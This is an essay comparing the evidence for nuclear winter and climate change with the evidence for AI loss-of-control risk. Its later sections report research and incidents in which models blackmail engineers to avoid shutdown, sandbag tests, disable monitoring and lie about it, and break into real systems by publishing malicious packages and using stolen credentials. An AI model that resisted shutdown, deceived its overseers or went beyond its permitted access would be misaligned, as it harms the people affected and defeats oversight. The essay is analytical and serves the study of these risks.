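A climate sensitivity of 2 °C would make the warming about 1.2 °C. Nobody can avoid the conclusion by doubting that the condition holds. Forecasts for 2100 also depend on future emissions, which are unknown, but governments and companies can observe emissions each year and change course. Nuclear winter offers no such gradual evidence, because nobody could measure the soot until the cities had burned.

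The best reply is that people often act on conditional truths. A family insures its house because a fire would ruin it, without knowing that there will be one. Xia and colleagues estimated that about 255 million people would be without food after a war that put 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. If there were only a 10% chance that such a war would produce that much soot, the expected number would still be

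0.10 × 255 million ≈ 25 million people

This justifies spending money to find out whether the 10% should be 50% or 1%. It also matters to countries that would take no part in the war. Sagan wrote in 1983 that India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia could collapse "without a single bomb being dropped" on them. Deterrence between the nuclear powers does not feed such countries, but grain stores and trade agreements might.

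This reply works only if the condition is plausible. Otherwise it would justify precautions against any disaster someone can describe. The weapons needed for a nuclear winter exist, and bombing has caused firestorms. But simulations by two weapons laboratories disagree about whether a war with 100 small bombs would send much soot high enough to affect the climate. In 1985 the National Research Council called nuclear winter a "clear possibility", which still seems fair for a large war. For a small war, the evidence is too divided to support more than "possible".

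How strong the evidence must be also depends on what it is meant to justify. Scouras and colleagues considered four courses: leaving things as they are, doing more research, taking limited precautions against the effects, and making the world safe from nuclear winter. They recommended a sustained research programme and renewed attention in nuclear policy, even though they regard the science as unresolved. Research and food reserves would be useful even if the soot estimates proved too high. Cutting arsenals by 90% might be wise for other reasons, but a government that fears weakening deterrence could reasonably ask for better evidence than a conditional claim.

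### Crichton and Sagan on standards of evidence

The best-known attack on nuclear winter from outside science is *Aliens Cause Global Warming* (Crichton, 2003), a lecture the novelist Michael Crichton gave at the California Institute of Technology. He compared the TTAPS calculation to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying several unknown quantities. He argued that the inputs to both were guesses, and that "an expression that can mean anything means nothing". He concluded that nuclear winter was a meaningless formula, supported by bad science and promoted through a media campaign for political ends.

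Several of Crichton's complaints are right. The publicity began before the *Science* papers appeared, the forecast for Kuwait failed, and nobody knew how much smoke burning cities would make. Crichton also reports that when Ehrlich was asked in 1983 how reliable the findings were, he called them "extremely robust" and cited the agreement of a large group of scientists. The number of biologists who agreed was a poor substitute for evidence, because they had no relevant experiments.

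Crichton's central argument, that a product of uncertain factors can be "anything", is much weaker, because such a product still has limits. Levi and Rothman's ranges gave between 4 and 318 Tg of smoke, which is too wide to settle the policy question but still rules out values outside it. Researchers have since used oil fires and wildfires to measure several of the inputs that Crichton called "simply unknowable", and they could measure the smoke from burning buildings too.

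Crichton also got some facts wrong. The 35 °C drop was calculated for a planet without oceans and applied to land far from the sea, but Crichton presented it as a global change. (A friendlier account, Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, makes a similar mistake by presenting land temperatures of −15 to −25 °C as drops in the global average.) The *Science* papers came less than eight weeks after the *Parade* article, not "months later" as Crichton wrote. Crichton concluded that nobody dares to criticise a claim with a catchy name and a strong campaign behind it, but Teller, Singer, Maddox, Emanuel, Rathjens and Seitz had all publicly criticised nuclear winter by 1986.

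The milder charge that politics discouraged criticism has some merit. Crichton quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson as calling the work atrocious science but asking who wants "to be accused of being in favor of nuclear war". In a 1988 study, Martin concluded that political interests seemed to have influenced both the assumptions in the models and the criticisms of them. But Sagan consulted likely opponents of the argument. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, he thanks Dyson, Teller and Rathjens, among others, for discussions or for reviewing a draft.

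In the lecture's most quoted passage, Crichton calls consensus irrelevant to science. Skeptical Science's *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'* replies that Crichton never defines consensus and reduces science to clear, proven facts. Crichton is right that agreement doesn't make a claim true, and gives good examples of mistaken consensus among doctors and geologists. But new evidence corrected those errors by convincing other specialists, which produced a new consensus. Someone who can't check a climate model has to rely partly on what specialists think, and should ask which claim they agree on and what evidence persuaded them.

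Sagan had proposed a better standard twenty years before Crichton's lecture. He opened his *Foreign Affairs* article by writing that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters". Seitz (1986) put this sentence at the head of his *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, and used it against TTAPS, declaring that the theory had been laid to rest.

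By Sagan's own standard, the mechanism was well supported in 1983 because it rested on measured properties of soot. The threshold fell well short of that standard because it depended heavily on the 100-megaton attack and its altered inputs. In the same article, Sagan also wrote that it is wise to contemplate the worst. That advice is compatible with his standard if the standard applies to what scientists assert and the advice to what they investigate. Sagan mistakenly used the advice to support a specific number of warheads.

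Crichton's standard treats an estimate from poorly known inputs as worthless, so it would have ruled out the investigation as well. Arrhenius's estimate of climate sensitivity also relied on poor measurements, but it was useful because later scientists could see which inputs to measure again.

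## How far does AI risk resemble these two sciences?

The most debated catastrophe that advanced AI might cause is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. Several writers have drawn on nuclear winter and climate science to picture this danger, warn the public about it or assess the evidence.

### Who has made the comparison?

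In 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack (2024) objected that comparing AI to the sudden effects of nuclear weapons encouraged the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the arms race so dangerous. They thought AI was more like a nuclear winter, because it disrupts global systems through uncertain and complex cascades. Their examples were disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken democracy.

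The comparison works well for harm that spreads far from its source, as famine would after a nuclear war. But it draws on the last step in the nuclear winter chain, society's response, which is one of the least understood. The AI examples have no counterpart to the well-measured physics in the middle of the chain.

Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, looked for lessons in how scientists warned the public about nuclear weapons and climate change. They advised researchers to keep repeating that a global catastrophe is possible, to model disasters that are too dangerous to wait for, and to publicise the results even when that is controversial. They also wanted scientists to admit that rapid technological progress carries risks, and to work more closely with public movements. They credited the nuclear winter campaign with helping bring about arms control in the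 1980s.

However, they warned that questions about the exact size or timing of such risks "are not amenable to precise answers", and that public demand for precision had led some people to make claims that later proved wrong. Sagan's warhead threshold shows how hard it is to follow all of this advice at once, because a specific number attracts attention even when the evidence for it is weak. A campaign's political success is also not evidence that its estimates were right.

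The Bulletin also sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. Its *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* listed AI beside nuclear war and climate change, but called AI a "potential threat". Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asked the chair of the committee that sets the clock why rogue AI did not come first.

### Does AI have its own IPCC?

The closest counterpart to the IPCC's reports is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. Like the IPCC, they summarised existing research, sent drafts to many outside reviewers and made no policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares this panel with the IPCC.

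| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between main reports | 6 to 7 years | About a year | A year, with short briefs in between |
| What governments do | Help to set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries | Nominate an advisory panel | Appoint the 40 members through the General Assembly |
| Who has the final say on the text | Governments for the summaries, scientists for the evidence | The writing team and its chair | The panel |

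The IPCC's slow procedure gives reviewers time to find mistakes, and governments can't easily disown a summary they approved. The AI assessments are written faster because a report that took six years would describe obsolete systems, but they lose some of these advantages as a result. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

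The largest difference is in what the assessors can conclude. The IPCC gives a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2.5 to 4 °C. Bengio and colleagues give no range for loss of control, and report that some experts find it implausible while others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful policies, and those that wait may act too late. The UN panel made the same point in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

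### What AI risk lacks

Climate scientists agree on an equation for warming, which divides the forcing by the extra heat lost per degree, but argue about the values. AI risk has no accepted formula of this kind. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call such assumptions far more tenuous than those behind estimates of asteroid risk. Even a correct estimate of the computing needed would not show whether people could control the AI.

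*A measured quantity like radiative forcing.* The best-known measurement in AI is the length of the tasks that systems can complete. Bengio and colleagues report that it has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) gives the UN panel's figure for the complexity of tasks as every four to seven months. Over three years, that range implies growth by a factor of

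2^(36 ÷ 7) ≈ 35 to 2^(36 ÷ 4) = 512

This is a real trend in what AI can do, but nobody knows how to convert it into a chance of harm. Some regulators instead use the amount of computing that went into training a model, but this has become less reliable because developers can now improve a model's answers by giving it more computing while it runs. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, has the same warming effect whoever emits it.

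*A model hierarchy.* AI researchers have simple cases. In one experiment, they trained a program to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This is a clear example of misalignment, in which a system's goals conflict with what people intended. But no theory connects the coin game to a large commercial model in the way that a hand calculation of warming connects to a full climate simulation. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour of today's systems would scale up to a loss of control.

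AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, whereas soot absorbs the same amount of light whether or not an aircraft is measuring it. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a task might be a test of its alignment. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 20% of models are misaligned, that a test catches 90% of those, and that every other model passes. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is then

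0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.80) ≈ 2%

If half of the misaligned models recognise the test and behave well, the chance becomes

0.11 ÷ (0.11 + 0.80) ≈ 12%

Both sciences study mechanisms that people cannot redesign. Governments can choose how much carbon dioxide to allow, for example, but not how it absorbs infrared. In contrast, developers choose how to train an AI system, and its users choose what it may do, such as whether it can spend money or run code. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate scientists can compare a policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. A forecast of AI risk therefore depends on how much safety work it assumes, and forecasters often don't state that assumption.

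### What AI researchers can do that climate scientists can't

AI researchers can run experiments that change one thing and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with burning cities. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their scores on standard tests hardly changed. The experiment shows that the training caused the increase in errors and that standard tests did not detect it.

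Laboratory results can still mislead. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. That shows the models were capable of this, but the instruction makes it weak evidence of how they would behave in ordinary use.

New AI systems also appear every few months, so researchers can check a prediction quickly. Nuclear winter researchers predicted in 1985 that sunlight would lift smoke into the stratosphere, and waited until 2017 to see it happen. But a finding about one AI model may not hold for the next.

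Failures in real use are another kind of evidence. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues, who covered research published before December 2025, wrote that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control. They listed three conditions for one: sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that allows it. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the UN panel's announcement of a brief on the incident, Bengio said that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

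The incident makes it much harder to dismiss misaligned behaviour as something that happens only in experiments. It supports the list of conditions less strongly, because almost any harmful act requires a motive, an ability and an opportunity. The incident also ended, so it was not an irreversible loss. The panel's default interpretation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to relax.

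Outsiders can't always use these advantages. Robock's group found the main weakness in the Los Alamos fire simulation by calculating how much fuel the suburb contained. AI companies, however, usually keep their training data secret, and their most capable systems may be available only to their own staff. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few independent researchers can repeat the work.

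### Should governments use estimates of the chance of extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI or anything close to one. A forecaster can also use a theory. For asteroids, scientists work out how often large ones strike from thousands of small impacts, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another and gave these estimates for extinction by 2100:

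| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Experts in forecasting | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

A good record on other questions would not settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who does too, but never gives a figure below 1%. If the lowest figure is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart is roughly 1/ε⁴ with one common scoring method and 1/ε⁶ with another:

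1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million
1 ÷ 0.01⁶ = 1 trillion

This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's record to distinguish 1% from one in a million, but it is weaker for larger probabilities. If the second forecaster never gave a probability below 10%, the first method would need only about 10,000 forecasts, which a large forecasting site could collect.

Some estimates of AI risk, like the estimates of soot, multiply several uncertain numbers, in this case the chances of each step towards a catastrophe. The result depends on how the forecaster treats the uncertainty. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a risk of about 1.6% and warned that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose that a catastrophe needs two steps, and that the chance of each is equally likely to be 1% or 100%, independently of the other. The chance of catastrophe is then about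 25% on average but 1% or less in three cases out of four, and both figures correctly summarise the same beliefs.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. This criticism mostly doesn't apply, because they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events and object only that estimates of extinction risk from AI lack justification. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities in policy, partly because they show who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to forecast progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it doesn't justify a forecast of extinction.

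A reader made a better objection, writing that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it. They sensibly recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but the same reasoning favours policies that would also help if the risk were high.

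A year earlier, Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, had argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They were answering an editorial in *Nature* that had called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. Their example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the actual risk was about 1 in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggested a crude upper limit of 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

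On this view, a government doesn't need an exact estimate, only a reason to doubt that the risk is below the limit. But nobody could show that the risk from a novel danger is below the limit, so the rule needs a test of plausibility, as the conditional warning about nuclear winter does. The Challenger engineers passed such a test because they had data on how cold affected the seals, and that evidence made their case strong whatever number they attached to it.

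Nuclear war, like AI risk, lacks firm probabilities. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 study that put the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%, and comment that we may never know the true odds. The National Academies committee likewise described four example wars without tying them to particular climate outcomes. But it could name measurements that would reduce the uncertainty, such as those of smoke from burning buildings. Participants in the AI tournament had no such measurement to settle their dispute, and few changed their minds.

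## Which AI risk claims can be revised without giving up the case?

The argument that people could lose control of AI rests mainly on two causal claims. One is that training on an imperfect measure rewards behaviour that satisfies the measure but not the intention behind it, which is called reward hacking. The other, known as instrumental convergence, is that an agent with almost any goal has reason to keep its resources and options. Both claims could stay true even if researchers greatly revised their estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, how fast models improve, how often they misbehave or how likely a catastrophe is.

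In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the mechanisms are already well enough established to conclude that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They decline to say when someone will build it. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because they think the arguments for it make doubtful assumptions about how companies use AI.

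### Training on an imperfect measure

For reward hacking to happen, the measure must have a loophole, the system must find it during training, and using it must pay better than doing the job. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time. A trick that only fools the tests passes 60% of the time, unless a reviewer notices it and cancels the reward. If reviewers catch a share d of the tricks, cheating pays better when

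0.6 × (1 − d) > 0.3

which is whenever they catch fewer than half. Developers can therefore stop this particular cheat by checking more carefully, or by teaching the model to solve more of the problems honestly.

Designers can't expect to close every loophole in the measures they use to train AI systems. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that if a system could behave in any way at all, a higher score could accompany a result the designers like less, except in trivial cases such as a measure that gives everything the same score. The proof doesn't show that a system will find the loopholes during training, or that the results will be dangerous.

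In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment that tests the mechanism fairly directly. Its researchers trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The model could complete its task only by stealing an administrator's credentials, uploading a malicious dataset and using a leaked access token to read private data. The variant did this in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did.

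This is evidence about a mechanism, because the researchers changed the training and the behaviour changed with it. It also supports a stronger claim, that a model which learns to cheat on its training tasks becomes more likely to break other rules. If the variant had behaved like the ordinary model, that would have counted against this stronger claim. The basic account of reward hacking would be in doubt if models trained with an obvious loophole did not learn to use it, or if cheating stayed just as common after developers closed it. The 38% is a poor guide to how often models will attack anyone, since the training deliberately encouraged cheating and the researchers had made the exploits easy.

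### Keeping resources and options

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the standard versions of instrumental convergence. For most goals, an agent will achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and has more money, computing power or influence, so it has a reason to secure these things. The claim applies only to agents that pursue a goal over time and can foresee what would get in the way. Even for those agents, other reasons can outweigh these.

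Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in 2021. As a simple case, suppose that an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves nine others open. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent wants most, the share of goals that favour staying on is

9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%

With 99 outcomes open, it would be 99%. But developers don't pick goals at random, and an agent that wants to stop when told to gains nothing from the other outcomes. The theorem supports a claim about most possible goals, but it doesn't show which goals training produces.

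The best-known evidence comes from tests in which a model working for a fictional company learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Many models blackmailed the engineer. Some gave the standard theoretical reason, writing that being shut down would stop them from serving their goal.

Two results suggest another cause. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report released with the model in May 2025, gives a blackmail rate of 84% even when emails in the test scenario said that the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values. An agent that cared only about its goal would have had little reason to resist such a replacement. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They concluded that the model was treating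 the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs do in fiction.

A dramatic scenario is a poor way to tell whether a model is acting strategically or playing out a story, and the drama was deliberate. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A better test would vary only whether shutdown or a lack of resources would interfere with the goal. If capable agents resisted just as often when resisting couldn't help them achieve the goal, instrumental convergence would not explain their behaviour.

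Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the misbehaviour away. They averaged Sonnet 4's results over three scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
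| The same, with the model explaining its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The model advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About zero |

The advice worked with 1/28 as much text as the largest set of dilemmas, even though it was much less like the test. The reasons in the advice seem to have mattered most. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

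These figures are rates, and rates for one kind of test. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the score on those dilemmas but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Even in familiar situations, a clean record has limits. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about

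3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

with 95% confidence, or 30,000 times in ten million similar situations.

The study does bear on instrumental convergence in one way. The retrained model had the same goal in its instructions and faced the same shutdown, but it left the engineer alone, so a goal and a threat are not enough to make a model resist. This is compatible with the claim about reasons, but it counts against the expectation that every system with a goal will resist shutdown. The study has little bearing on reward hacking, which Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to reduce.

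### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's September assessment mainly covered four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was asked to find a hidden piece of information and told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. To register, it looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to buy one, and eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

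Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It called them closer to operational failures because the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos agreed the next day, and his *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treated the break-ins as a containment failure, like the one at OpenAI. Anthropic still accepts that proper isolation would have prevented them. But the lack of isolation explains only how the models reached real systems, not why one of them carried on.

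The researchers reran Mythos 5 from chosen points with the evidence altered. When it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns that acknowledged it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went outside the test stayed at about 45%. Telling the model plainly that the system was live on the public internet always stopped the upload by the original route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came last, but 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since.

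When it had no task to finish, the model could recognize evidence that systems were real. Separate copies that were shown each piece of evidence alone classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, whereas during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly identified the systems as real for 1% of its actions. These experiments are evidence that pursuing a task biases how a model interprets signs that it should stop. This mechanism is narrower than the two in the general argument.

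The incidents are only indirect evidence of reward hacking. Anthropic found no single cause in the training, and biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simple idea that the training rewarded it. The search for money, phone numbers and accounts fits instrumental convergence better, since the model sought them only as means to complete its task. However, Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide anything. An unreleased research model had broken into other companies' systems after its target went offline. When the researchers reran it from that point with permission to give up, it gave up within four turns every time, which an agent intent on keeping its options open would not do.

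Anthropic also built simulations to compare the models, including 150 runs of a task like the one in the worst incident:

| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful act in the copied task | 39% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to escape a closed environment | 35% | 59% | 15% | 0% |

These rates are useful mainly for comparison. With 150 runs, each figure near 30% has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so the first test shows no clear difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often the situations it created arise in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described its simulated surroundings as at least partly fake.

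Both camps can cite the incidents as evidence. Mythos 5 behaved in a way that its developers neither wanted nor foresaw, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect from systems that companies train without understanding. Anthropic has also published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. But the conclusion that everyone would die also requires systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can stop, whereas the models that broke in were pursuing a task people had given them.

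Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies won't trust a system with important work until it has proved reliable on less important work, so a badly misaligned one should fail early and do little damage. That is partly what happened, since the failures came in tests, the damage was limited, and newer models behave better. But Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned it of such severe misalignment, and it did not discover one January incident until August. The evidence so far establishes that training can produce rule-breaking that developers did not intend, but not that real systems seek power for its own sake or for goals they have kept hidden.

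### Why METR judged the risk low

An estimate of risk can be low because the danger isn't there, or because one condition for it is missing. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models the company had in mid-July, including Mythos 5, and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the reasoning in October, and its review is a clear example of a missing condition.

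In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

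The risk is roughly a product:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model is badly misaligned × chance that it is able to cause a catastrophe × chance that the safeguards fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 20%, 1% and 50%. The result is 0.1%. If the next model is no better aligned but has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the result becomes

20% × 50% × 50% = 5%

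which is fifty times as high. Now suppose that another company also arrives at 0.1%, but because it has excellent evidence of alignment:

0.4% × 50% × 50% = 0.1%

Even if its next model could certainly cause a catastrophe, the risk would only double to 0.2%. Both companies would publish the same risk estimate, but only one could keep using it for its next model.

METR's verdict resembles the Livermore finding that fires with little fuel would send little soot into the stratosphere. A denser city would need a new estimate, but the result for the first city would still be correct. METR's "low" rating likewise applied to the models of July 2026. It was not evidence against reward hacking or instrumental convergence, and a higher rating for a later model would not show that METR had been wrong.

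Cities change their building materials over decades, whereas AI capabilities change within months. The measurements of task length come from METR, which calls them time horizons. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a note by one of the measure's creators, who wrote that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. That implies a doubling time of

9 ÷ log₂ 6 ≈ 3.5 months

or half the seven months of the longer trend. A little over three months passed between the models' cut-off date and METR's review. At those two rates, time horizons would have grown by roughly 40 to 90% before the verdict even appeared.

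The condition is also becoming harder to check. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it would need more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities by testing alone. It thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research, though it still judged the catastrophic risk from them low. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that such capabilities were getting harder to measure. A risk estimate that is low because capabilities are limited becomes unsafe to rely on once nobody can tell what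 those limits are.

### Changed dates, ratings and theories

The five tests for telling a fair revision from an evasion also apply to people who warn of AI risk and to sceptics, and they work best on dates. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described AI overtaking human researchers in 2027. By that November, Kokotajlo said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030. This revision passes the tests because neither mechanism depends on the date, events forced the change, and the new date made the warning less urgent. Critics who thought it refuted the whole case were mistaken.

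A forecaster who moves the predicted date later after a slow year should also move it earlier after a fast one like 2026. If the date always stays a few years away, the forecast doesn't predict anything that others can check.

Estimates of how fast AI is improving can also be revised. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in METR's underlying collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. This could make the measured time horizons too long, but it would exaggerate their growth only if newer models had seen more of the answers than older ones. METR itself warned in a note that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. Neither issue affects whether training rewards cheating.

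Sceptical forecasts of the speed of AI progress have done worse. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the forecasting experts gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasting experts also gave a lower median probability of extinction than the AI experts did. Their mistake about mathematics doesn't show that their extinction estimate is too low, but anyone who based that estimate on slow progress should reconsider it.

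Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned actions. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's rating was still "very low" in February 2026 and rose to "low" in August. A company protecting its reputation would have been slow to raise its rating, so the change deserves some credit. But the change is hard to test, because a move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or that it grew twentyfold.

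Anthropic also changed its account of the break-ins. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the security failure. In September the company withdrew its July interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. New experiments forced this revision, which went against the company's interests, so it passes the test. Anthropic took longer to change its public message. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and walked this back only later.

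Narayanan and Kapoor made their position more precise in a November 2025 essay written jointly with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI with very general human-level abilities, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. This counts as a clarification because they named a development that would overturn their view. It also makes their view conditional, so today's AI being normal is no evidence about what strong AGI would do.

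They can also explain why rapid progress in 2026 hasn't refuted them. From the start they distinguished what AI can do from how quickly people adopt it, and they predicted that adoption would take decades. That prediction looks weakest inside AI companies. One item on Calvin's list is that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. If adoption is fastest where AI is used to build more AI, slow adoption elsewhere offers less protection.

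The hardest revision to judge is about how an AI's goals go wrong. Many early warnings described a machine that follows an instruction too literally, and in 2007 Yudkowsky wrote about how hard it is to state a wish completely. But language models turned out to understand quite well what people mean, and in 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this counted against part of the older case. Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had expected a superintelligent machine not to care what people meant, and had never expected it to misunderstand them.

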